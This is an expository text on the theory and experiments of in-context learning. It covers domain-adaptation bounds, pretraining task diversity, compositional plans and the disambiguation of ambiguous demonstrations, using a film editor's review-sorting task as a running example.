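Transfer-learning theory allows inputs to come from different distributions. It studies learners that have plenty of data from one setting, the source, but must do well in another, the target, where they have few labels or none. For example, an email provider might train a spam filter on its existing users' mail and then use it for a new user. For a prompted language model, the source is the pretraining text, the target is the editor's task, and the demonstrations are the only labelled target data.

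### Bounding the error in a new domain

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. Let $H$ be the set of rules the learner can choose from. Every rule $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda,$$

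where $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates in the source and the target. The middle term is the divergence between the domains:

$$\tfrac12\, d(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|P_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - P_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\bigr|.$$

This is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of rules in $H$ disagrees. The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in $H$ can reach.

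The bound follows from comparing $h$ with the best joint rule. Whenever $h$ is wrong in the target, either the joint rule is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ more often in the target than in the source, and their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Adding these up gives the three terms.

Suppose $H$ contains only two rules, sorting by sentiment and sorting by genre. The editor's first magazine liked every comedy and nothing else, so the two rules give the same labels throughout its archive. At the second magazine they differ only on negative reviews of comedies, which make up 3% of the total. The divergence term is therefore 3%, and the joint error is zero because sentiment is correct at both magazines. A model that sorts by genre makes no errors in the source, so the bound on its target error is 3%, which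 equals its actual error.

The joint error covers cases where the two magazines would label the same review differently. Suppose both publish the same kinds of review and a fifth are mixed, but the first magazine counts mixed reviews as positive and the second counts them as negative. The divergence is now zero, yet any rule will get each mixed review wrong at one magazine or the other, so the joint error is 20%.

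The divergence can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does so easily, that is evidence that the domains differ. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of the other products and tested them on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the source reviews were easier to tell apart from the clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. They ignored the joint error because they reasonably assumed that one list of positive and negative words should work for every product.

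### What changes when the weights are frozen

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner found $h$, so the bound also holds for a model with frozen weights. But a prompted model's input includes the demonstrations and separators as well as the query, so the divergence must compare the editor's whole prompts with passages of pretraining text. The web contains many film reviews but probably few lists of film reviews tagged 1 and 0. Models with low source error can still differ widely in target error, as the Transformer and the LSTM did when Xie and colleagues compared them on prompts.

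The bound is also too loose to be useful. A large network can represent so many rules that some pair of them will agree on nearly all web pages and disagree on nearly all of the editor's prompts. The divergence term is then close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

The joint error here is the lowest total error that a single predictor can have on pretraining text and on the editor's prompts. Demonstrations can reduce it. If one magazine uses 1 for praise and another uses 1 for comedy, a rule that uses only the review can't label correctly for both, but a rule that also uses the demonstrations can. Demonstrations that fit both labeling schemes don't help in this way. If the label after such a prompt would follow sentiment in pretraining text but the editor means genre, no predictor can label a badly reviewed comedy correctly in both domains.

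A few demonstrations are not enough to measure the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. If a rule chosen in advance gets all sixteen randomly drawn demonstrations right, its true error could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

"A Theory of Learning from Different Domains" also derives how much weight a learner should give to target labels when it trains on both source and target data. With values close to those of the product reviews, a learner with more than 3,130 target labels should ignore the source data, however much there is. Prompts usually hold far fewer demonstrations than that, so the editor needs the model to rely heavily on pretraining. But the editor can't set the weight, because the frozen network determines how far demonstrations override prior knowledge.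 The experiments with flipped labels showed that models may keep relying on pretraining when they shouldn't.

### Building a new rule from familiar features

Often no existing rule fits the editor's task, but the model already represents the features that the right rule would use. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed this case. They assume that every task applies its own simple rule to the output of a shared representation, a function that turns each input into a short list of features. The learner first estimates the representation from $M$ training tasks with $s$ examples each. It then keeps the representation and fits a rule for the new task to $n$ fresh examples. Its error exceeds the best achievable by at most about

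$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{rep}} + M\,C_{\text{task}}}{M s}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{n}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{rep}}$ and $C_{\text{task}}$ measure the complexity of the representation and of the individual rules, and $\nu$ measures the diversity of the training tasks. With enough training data, the first term becomes negligible and the number of fresh examples needed depends only on the complexity of the rule. If each input is a list of 1,000 numbers and the representation reduces it to 10 features, a linear classifier needs roughly a hundredth as many examples as it would on the raw lists.

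Diversity matters because training reveals the features only through the tasks that use them. If no training task uses a feature, the learner may represent it wrongly without paying any price, and a new task that needs the feature will fail. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the training tasks diverse if, for any candidate representation,

$$\text{worst extra error on a new task} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average extra error on the training tasks}}{\nu} + \text{a small constant}.$$

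Suppose the representation has two features, praise and comedy, and each training task uses just one. For linear rules, $\nu$ is then the share of tasks that use the rarer feature. It is 0.5 if the tasks split evenly, but 0.01 if only 1% of them use comedy, which makes the first term of the bound fifty times larger. That term shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so making up the difference would take 2,500 times as many examples per training task, and adding more praise tasks would not help.

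A model plausibly learns the representation during pretraining. The analogy is weaker for the new task, because the theorem has the learner minimise its error on the new examples, which in practice often means retraining the last layers of a network. A prompted model's weights don't change, so its computation on the prompt would have to find a good rule. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) cites several proofs that transformers can implement gradient descent, the standard method for fitting weights, on the examples in a prompt. So a frozen network could do what the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that pretraining produces such a network.

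The theorem also assumes that inputs follow the same distribution in every task, which is false when pretraining covers film reviews, restaurant reviews and legal contracts. It gives no usable numbers for prompts either, since one constant in its proof is 4,096. Only the general idea carries over to prompts, which is that a few demonstrations can be enough for a new rule if the pretraining tasks have together used the features the rule depends on.

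### How many pretraining tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a sharp version of the coverage requirement in small transformers trained on linear regression (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each task was a different linear rule, and the demonstrations were inputs paired with noisy outputs. They varied the number of distinct tasks while holding the total number of training sequences constant.

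When pretrained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor that assigns probability only to those tasks. They did as well as possible on the tasks they had seen but could not solve new ones. For example, if such a predictor is limited to slopes of −1 and +1, demonstrations of a rule with slope 0.6 make it assign more and more probability to +1. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, the networks learned much as they would have with unlimited tasks, and they could solve new ones.

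This can be reconciled with the principle that no number of demonstrations can make up for a prior of zero if the network's prior covers more than its training tasks. Azizian and Hasan describe the change as a switch between two Bayesian predictors, one for the tasks in the training set and one for the wider distribution from which those tasks came. Only the first gives a new linear rule a probability of zero. Searching a language model's pretraining text for a task would therefore not settle whether the model gives that task a nonzero prior.

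The threshold of 2,900 applies only to this setup. Azizian and Hasan note that in later work the number varies greatly between settings. The new tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment tested whether a network can generalize within that distribution, not outside it.

### Common tasks, rare tasks and the cost of covering both

Azizian and Hasan separate errors in task selection, which means working out the right task from the prompt, from errors in generalisation, which means doing as well on new tasks and sequences as on those seen in training. They study how each depends on the distribution of tasks in pretraining. In a heavy-tailed distribution, unusual tasks are more probable than under a bell curve.

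Their theorem on task selection concerns a Bayesian predictor. Let $\theta^*$ be the intended task and $\pi(\theta^*)$ its prior density. After $n$ demonstrations, the average divergence between a task drawn from the posterior and the intended task is at most

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right).$$

The divergence is related to the KL divergence and averaged over the demonstrations, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, selects which version to use. The second term essentially does not depend on the prior. As in the simple odds calculation, the prior matters only through its logarithm, but a bell curve falls off so steeply that even the logarithm can be large. The table gives $\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$, in nats, for tasks described by a single number, under a bell curve and a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three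 degrees of freedom and the same variance.

| Distance of the task from the centre, in standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 50.9 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

The heavy-tailed prior is slightly worse than the bell curve one or two standard deviations out, where many tasks lie, but much better for extreme tasks. At ten standard deviations, the bell curve would need about five times as many demonstrations to make the first term as small. If the prior is zero, a refined version of the theorem leaves an error that does not vanish with more demonstrations.

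The theorem on generalisation pulls the other way. It bounds the gap between a trained network's average loss on new tasks and its loss on the $M$ tasks in its training set. For a small enough failure probability $\delta$, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{L\sqrt{n}}{\delta^{1/q}\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + A\sqrt{n} + B n\right).$$

$L$ measures how sensitive the network is to a change in one example, $A$ how strongly the task shapes the data, and $B$ how strongly earlier examples influence later ones. The exponent $q$ is smaller when the task distribution has heavier tails. For 1,000 tasks and 99% confidence, the factor $1/\delta^{1/q}$ is 10 for a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and 1.7 for one with ten. Offsetting that difference would take about 36 times as many tasks. This is a rough guide, because the theorem leaves other factors that depend on $q$ unspecified.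 Intuitively, a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains a few extreme tasks, which may represent the other extreme tasks poorly.

#### Testing the trade-off

Azizian and Hasan trained small GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression with eight coefficients and up to 64 demonstrations. They drew the pretraining tasks from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then tested the networks on tasks whose mean they had shifted away from the pretraining mean. With an unlimited supply of pretraining tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed distributions did better for large ones. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on shifted tasks, as the theory predicts.

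The size of the trade-off depended on the kind of task. For a noisy process that keeps returning towards an average value, heavy tails helped under large shifts and did little harm on ordinary tasks. Another experiment used processes in which earlier values continue to influence later ones. Reducing the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when this dependence was strongest, but made almost no difference when it was weakest. Text also has long-range dependence, so wide task coverage may be especially important for language models, although nobody has measured this.

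The theorem on task selection less clearly explains the advantage of heavy-tailed pretraining under large shifts. In the regression experiment, shifting every coefficient by five standard deviations would raise the squared error of an ideal predictor with a bell-curve prior only from about 0.036 to 0.041 after 64 demonstrations, because by then the demonstrations far outweigh the prior. This predictor would also gain more from additional demonstrations on shifted tasks, where its initial error is larger. But the trained networks gained less from longer prompts as the shift grew, so they had apparently stopped behaving like ideal predictors on tasks far from their training. Heavy-tailed pretraining may have helped mainly by giving them practice on extreme tasks.

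Azizian and Hasan acknowledge that their evidence on task selection is indirect and that they tested only numerical tasks. They suggest that text with a long tail of task types might similarly improve steering towards unusual tasks while making generalisation harder. This fits earlier experiments on character recognition, in which heavier tails improved in-context learning only up to a point. An unusual version of a task will need more demonstrations than a common one. Since the editor can choose how to pose the task but can't change the pretraining mixture, it may be better to demonstrate a common version and convert the answers afterwards.

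### How far models extrapolate

Tripuraneni, who helped prove the theorem on task diversity, later studied what transformers do outside their pretraining tasks. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes these capabilities as "narrow", and Azizian and Hasan cite it among several papers that found in-context learning struggling on tasks from outside the pretraining distribution.

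The other three papers appeared in 2025, from groups led by Wang, Kwon and Goddard. Azizian and Hasan summarise all three as showing that in-context learning extrapolates only to a limited extent. Wang's group refined Lin and Lee's analysis of which task a model retrieves and extended it to tasks outside the pretraining distribution. In Lin and Lee's theory, enough demonstrations will move the predictor to any task, but a trained network matches that predictor only where training pushed it to.

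These studies mostly use controlled numerical tasks and ask for the answer without intermediate steps. They therefore provide little evidence of how far a large language model can generalize beyond its pretraining tasks, because such a model has seen far more kinds of task and can write down intermediate results and continue from them.

### Reaching an unsupported task through supported steps

Demonstrations that include intermediate results can help even when the prior on the complete task is zero. Tong and colleagues consider a task that was absent from pretraining but can be split into $K$ subtasks that were each present. Suppose the editor wants a code for how each critic rated the acting. This task may not have appeared in pretraining, but the model can probably pick out the sentences about acting, judge whether they are favourable, and look up a code in a list. At each step, the posterior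 only has to select a familiar subtask, using demonstrations that show the input and output of that step.

If a program calls the model separately for each step and passes on only the result, and $n$ is large enough, the final error is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k n} + \varepsilon_k\right).$$

The rate $\alpha_k$ measures how quickly the demonstrations of step $k$ distinguish it from rival subtasks, and $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that do not depend on the number of demonstrations, such as a low prior. The last term, $\varepsilon_k$, measures how far the model departs from the Bayesian predictor. The proof adds up the probabilities that each step is the first to go wrong, and it does not assume that errors in different steps are independent.

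One poorly identified step can account for nearly all of this sum. Suppose there are three steps, every $\beta_k$ is 1, the model is perfect, and $\alpha_k$ is 0.5 for the first two steps and 0.05 for the third. After 16 demonstrations, the first two steps contribute 0.03% each and the third contributes 45%. After 64, the third still contributes 4%. The editor would do better to find more informative demonstrations for that step, or to split it differently, than to add demonstrations to all three.

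More demonstrations need not reduce $\varepsilon_k$, and this matters most in long chains. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and cannot recover, a chain of 100 steps fails 63% of the time. Tong and colleagues give a formula for reaching a chosen final error in a chain of $K$ steps. The number of demonstrations needed per step grows only with the logarithm of $K$, but the permitted departure from the ideal predictor shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. For a final error of 5% over 100 steps, the permitted departure is only 0.025% per step. A longer plan can still have a better guarantee than a shorter one if its steps are sufficiently easier to identify.

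#### Testing supported and unsupported plans

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers wrap around after 16. They trained five small networks on only three operations: adding 1, doubling and subtracting 3. In that order, these turn $x$ into $2x-1$, which was never a training task. They then had the networks compute $2x-1$ in three ways: directly from demonstrations, through the three familiar operations, and through another three-step chain that begins with two unfamiliar operations. Eight per cent of the demonstrations' outputs were noise.

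| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when answering directly | 96.4% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Error with three familiar steps | 45.6% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Error with two unfamiliar steps | 87.7% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 89.8% |

The third row shows that writing intermediate results is not enough by itself. The first row is what one would expect of a predictor that can only choose among known tasks. Each of the three trained operations agrees with $2x-1$ on at most one of the 17 inputs, so applying any of them would be wrong 94% to 100% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 94% of the time. The networks were also trained on only three tasks, far fewer than the number at which the networks trained by Raventós and colleagues began to solve new ones, so a direct answer might succeed after broader training.

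The sum of the step errors closely predicted the final error. With four demonstrations, the sum was 7.4% and the final error was 7.2%. But as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the final error can't exceed this sum in any chain where later steps build on earlier ones. The result therefore doesn't test whether the guarantee for isolated steps holds when the model writes the whole chain in one response. In that case, the model also sees earlier steps and other demonstrations, which may distract it, so the bound needs an additional term for the resulting loss.

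They also tested seven-digit addition with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. One plan reduced the problem to six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by 10, while the other still required seven-digit additions. The model did substantially better with the first plan than when answering directly, and worse with the second. However, the first plan had an advantage because the model had been trained on 10,000 additional examples of each of its operations and no additional examples of those in the second.

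Most of the first plan's errors came in the last step. The plan had moved the unsupported operation there without removing it entirely. To add 1,234,561 and 1,323,212, for example, the model gets 2,557,770 and 3 and then has to add them, which is still a seven-digit addition, though an easy one.

Tong and colleagues supplied these plans themselves, and their theorem does not cover whether a model can find one. Demonstrations that show only the original input and the final answer may not reveal the steps either. In the editor's case, twenty reviews paired with acting codes may not be enough for the model to infer the rule. Writing out the relevant sentences and a verdict before each code divides the work into three familiar tasks.

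## When demonstrations fit more than one task

Demonstrations are ambiguous when two or more tasks fit them equally well. A model given ambiguous demonstrations can do a different task from the intended one, even if it knows the intended one well. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, and the model must complete the pair for the USA. The answer is Washington if the task is to name the capital, but New York if it is to name the largest city.

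Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be two tasks that give each of the demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_n$ the same probability. Then

$$\frac{P(t_1\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(t_2\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(t_1)}{P(t_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid t_1)}{P(d_i\mid t_2)} = \frac{P(t_1)}{P(t_2)}.$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because every factor in the product is 1. The odds between the two tasks therefore stay at their prior value for every $n$.

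Suppose the task "capital" has a prior probability of 3% and "largest city" has 1%. Demonstrations that fit both can rule out every other task, which raises the two probabilities to 75% and 25%. Adding fifty more countries whose capital is also their largest city would not change these probabilities. Adding a demonstration that pairs Australia with Sydney, its largest city but not its capital, would. If that pair is 19 times as likely under "largest city" as under "capital", the probability of "largest city" rises from 25% to 86%.

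Varying the demonstrations therefore matters more than adding more of them, but only if they vary in ways that distinguish the possible tasks. Demonstrations that pair countries from every continent with their capitals are still ambiguous if each capital is also the country's largest city. When the demonstrations fit more than one task, the model's existing biases determine which one it performs. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that many solutions fit any learner's data, so the learner's inductive biases have to select one.

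### Measuring a model's preference

Si and colleagues ran the founding experiment on these preferences. They took four standard tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They paired each task with rival features that predicted the labels equally well, such as the text's length, its source, or whether it ended in an exclamation mark.

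Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in shuffled order, eight labeled 1 and eight labeled 0. The researchers tested each model on 1,200 queries on which the two features disagreed, corrected for output bias, and averaged the results over three random prompts. The two models were davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and the post-trained text-davinci-002. The table shows how often each model followed the standard task rather than the rival feature.

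| Standard task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Entailment | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment on average. On entailment and question answering, the base model mostly followed the rival feature, while the post-trained model mostly followed the standard task. Si and colleagues suggest that this is because the post-trained model had seen similar tasks during instruction tuning. Neither model had a clear preference on toxicity.

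The case closest to the film editor's uses film and restaurant reviews, with demonstrations that fit both sentiment and source. The base model followed sentiment 56.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for text-davinci-002. An editor using the base model would have had a nearly even chance of getting the wrong task on any query where sentiment and source called for different labels.

### Trying to change the preference

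Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature in four ways. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful label words, added an instruction, added a fixed explanation before each label (such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark), or replaced half of the demonstrations with disambiguating ones, on which the features implied different labels. When the aim was the rival feature, text-davinci-002 averaged 30.5% before any of these changes. Explanations added 33.8 points, label words 24.4, instructions 24.2 and disambiguating demonstrations 21.1. For the base model, disambiguating demonstrations helped most, adding 18.6 points, while instructions lowered the score slightly.

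These averages hide very different results. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the rival feature instead of sentiment. (Two of the published pairs of figures don't add up to 100%, so the table subtracts the sentiment figures, which match the published averages, from 100%.)

| Rival feature | No change | Disambiguating demonstrations | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
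|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (film or restaurant) | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 14.6% | 49.5% |

Eight disambiguating demonstrations completely reversed the preference for sentiment over source, but did almost nothing when the intended feature was punctuation. The model probably hardly used punctuation as a feature, and a demonstration can't favour a rule that the model doesn't represent. Si and colleagues suspect something similar for another surface feature, word overlap between two sentences. A strong preference alone wouldn't explain the result, because eight demonstrations at 19 to 1 each would multiply the odds by about 17 billion. Explanations that named the punctuation mark helped much more, though guessing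 would also produce 49.5%.

The design of the disambiguating prompts may also have contributed. Half of their labels contradicted sentiment and half agreed with it, so as sentiment labels they would look random. Min and colleagues had found that models given random labels often still perform the familiar task. Disambiguating demonstrations work best when the model can easily recognise both features and has no overwhelming preference for either.

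### Simple rules and familiar rules

Si and colleagues did not establish where the preferences come from. One possible explanation is that models prefer simpler rules. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Occam's Razor*) gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted two rules. Under the simple rule, the label was the first digit. Under the complex rule, it was the majority of three other digits. GPT-4 followed the simple rule on queries where the two disagreed. When the demonstrations fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

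A Bayesian predictor can favor simple rules even when its prior gives simple and complex rules equal total weight, because fewer simple rules share that weight. With seven digits, there are 7 rules that copy one digit and 35 that take the majority of three. If each kind of rule has half of the prior, spread evenly, each copying rule starts out five times as probable as each majority rule. Demonstrations that fit both a copying rule and a majority rule leave the odds between them at 5 to 1.

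Deora and colleagues found the same behaviour in small transformers trained on two kinds of linear regression task, a complex kind where the output depended on all the input numbers and a simpler kind where it depended on only half of them. When the demonstrations came from the simpler kind and were too few to exclude the complex kind, the networks' predictions stayed close to the simpler solution. In a related experiment on sequences of symbols, networks trained only on complex tasks did not show this preference, which the other networks had learned from a mixture of simple and complex tasks.

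Simplicity can't fully explain which task a language model follows. "Label 1 if the review ends in an exclamation mark" is a very simple rule, but text-davinci-002 followed it on only 0.9% of the disagreement queries. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) also reports that models reasoning about invented worlds often propose hypotheses that explain every observation but are not the simplest. GPT-4 may have copied the first digit because copying is common in text, not because it is simple. For prompt writers, a task's familiarity is probably a better guide than its simplicity to which task a model will follow.

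### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment from Si and colleagues on leading models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 such puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to write down its rule as well as its answer. o3 solved 75.6% when the grids were written as numbers and it could use a programming tool, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures.

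About 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the demonstrations but missed the intended idea. The share for people was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The researchers meant the colour numbers as arbitrary codes, but writing the grids as numbers made this second rule possible. People looking at pictures could not have made this mistake, so some of the gap between people and models may come from the format of the grids.

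Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual few, so that a model with the wrong rule would be less likely to pass by luck. They tested open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles with three demonstrations each. The best model solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures must be mistakes in applying the right rule, since a single wrong cell fails the grid. But a model that solves seven of the ten grids may instead have found a different rule that usually gives the same answer as the intended one.

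These newer models can infer much harder rules from a few examples than the GPT-3 models could. They also find more elaborate patterns, so they have more ways to fit the same demonstrations. Greater ability does not remove the ambiguity, because the prompt lacks the information needed to resolve it. It can only help if the model's preferences come closer to those of the person who wrote the demonstrations.

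### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations compared

In an appendix to their paper, Tong and colleagues compared ambiguous and identifying demonstrations on two Qwen3 models, with 235 billion and 30 billion weights. In one task the model had to match a country with a sport, and in the other a company with a person, such as its founder. For each task they wrote ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, and ten identifying pairs, which pointed more strongly to one rule. They drew two, four or eight demonstrations from one pool or the other and took the queries from the same fixed list in both conditions. These are the average accuracies over five runs of 100 prompts:

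| Task | Model | Pool | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 235B | ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| Sports | 235B | identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| Sports | 30B | ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Sports | 30B | identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| People | 235B | ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| People | 235B | identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |
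| People | 30B | ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| People | 30B | identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Two identifying demonstrations beat eight ambiguous ones in every case, though only narrowly for the smaller model on sports. Accuracy on sports closely followed the theory, staying low with any number of ambiguous demonstrations and rising steadily with identifying ones. The gap between the two kinds of demonstration grew to about 40 points for sports as demonstrations were added, but stayed between 17 and 23 points for people, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally grows.

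Each pool had only ten pairs, so any two prompts with eight demonstrations from the same pool share at least six. The results could therefore depend on the particular pairs the researchers wrote. The pools also differed in more than ambiguity. The identifying sports were distinctive national or traditional ones, which may be easier to associate with a country.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so a demonstration that uses it carries no information about the task. Identifying inputs give a different answer under each operation. The researchers varied the share of identifying demonstrations and calculated that the average evidence per demonstration is 5.41 nats times that share. When the share is zero, an ideal predictor's weight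 on the right operation stays at its prior of one third.

With eight demonstrations, of which a quarter were identifying on average, the ideal predictor still put an average of 7.5% of its weight on the wrong operations. Most of that weight comes from the roughly 10% of random draws that contain no identifying demonstration. The trained networks did much worse, with an error of 45.2%.

Ambiguous demonstrations also seem to have increased the networks' error, although they would not affect an ideal predictor. Error was 6.3% with eight demonstrations that all identified the task, but 13.2% with 32 demonstrations, of which about eight identified it. Random variation in the number that identified the task accounts for only part of that difference.

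### When every demonstration is correct

Ambiguities are hardest to notice when the demonstrations contain no errors. One kind arises when a cue is reliable in the source of the demonstrations but not where the editor will use the prompt. Genre was such a cue in the first magazine's archive, and adding more reviews from that archive can't expose the problem. The editor has to add a review from elsewhere or rewrite one so that a comedy gets a negative review.

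In a second kind of case, the demonstrations never include a rule's exceptions. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave models up to eight statements paired with the corresponding questions. Changing "The dog near the gate has eaten" to "Has the dog near the gate eaten?" fits both "move the main auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". The two rules differ on "The dog that has barked hasn't eaten", where the second rule produces nonsense.

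Most of the models did well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the exceptions varied widely. Models pretrained on more code tended to do better. Adding a written analysis of each sentence often improved accuracy on ordinary sentences but not on the exceptions, so a test with only ordinary sentences would have made the analysis look more useful than it was.

The third kind occurs when all the demonstrations come from one narrow setting. If the editor wants to sort reviews of anything but demonstrates only with films, the prompt fits both "sort film reviews" and "sort reviews". It may even favor the narrow task. Suppose films make up a quarter of all reviews, and the model treats the inputs as random draws from the task. Each film review is then four times as likely under the narrow task, and eight of them multiply the odds of the narrow task over the broad one by more than 65,000.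 If the query were a restaurant review, it would count against the narrow task, and an ideal predictor would switch back to the broad one.

Real models may not recover so easily. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, found that the models did sharply worse on grid puzzles outside the training distribution, even when the rule stayed the same and only the scale of the grid changed. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. After a single number, o1-mini stuck to that number, while people also considered nearby numbers and rules such as "multiples of 5". After three numbers, both o1-mini and people relied mainly on rules. So a single demonstration may suggest a narrower task to a model than to the person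 who wrote it.

### Building a disambiguating set

To build a set of demonstrations that excludes rival tasks, the editor should list the rivals and choose inputs on which they give different labels from the intended task. Suppose the rivals to sentiment are genre and length. These four reviews are enough to rule out both:

| Review | Label for sentiment | Label if comedies are 1 | Label if short reviews are 1 |
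|---|---|---|---|
| Short, favourable review of a comedy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, favourable review of a drama | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, unfavourable review of a comedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short, unfavourable review of a drama | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rival task gives the wrong label for two of the four demonstrations. At 19 to 1 for each disagreement, two disagreements make the odds against a rival 361 to 1, enough to overcome a moderate preference for it. However, a rival should not disagree with sentiment on every demonstration, because the opposite rule would then fit. If every favourable review were of a drama and every unfavourable one of a comedy, "dramas are 1" would fit every label, and the set would be ambiguous again.

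The four reviews still fit a more complicated rule, under which short reviews of comedies and long reviews of dramas are positive. Adding a long, favourable review of a comedy would exclude it. Sentiment, genre and length, with two values each, give eight combinations, and including one review of each excludes every rule that uses only genre and length. Most editors could reasonably use fewer than eight, because a model is unlikely to follow such an odd rule instead of sentiment.

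For each plausible alternative task, two or three demonstrations that rule it out are safer than one, even if one is logically enough. *UNVEILING* (2025) studied puzzles in which a model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Most models scored lower when more of the grammatical features had exactly enough examples to reveal them, and higher when there were extra examples.

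Careful selection can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), a program that learns logical rules fully matched the correct rules with 77 hand-picked demonstrations, whereas the standard runs used 209. This program is not a language model, but careful selection helps both by ruling out more of the alternatives with each example.

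The main limit of this method is that the editor has to think of a rival before excluding it. Even specialists miss some. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their generated puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. A language model can help find rivals. *UNMASK* (2026) uses one to read batches of training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that they share, each with a short test that a computer can run on any text. The editor could run such tests on the demonstrations and check whether any pattern matches the labels.

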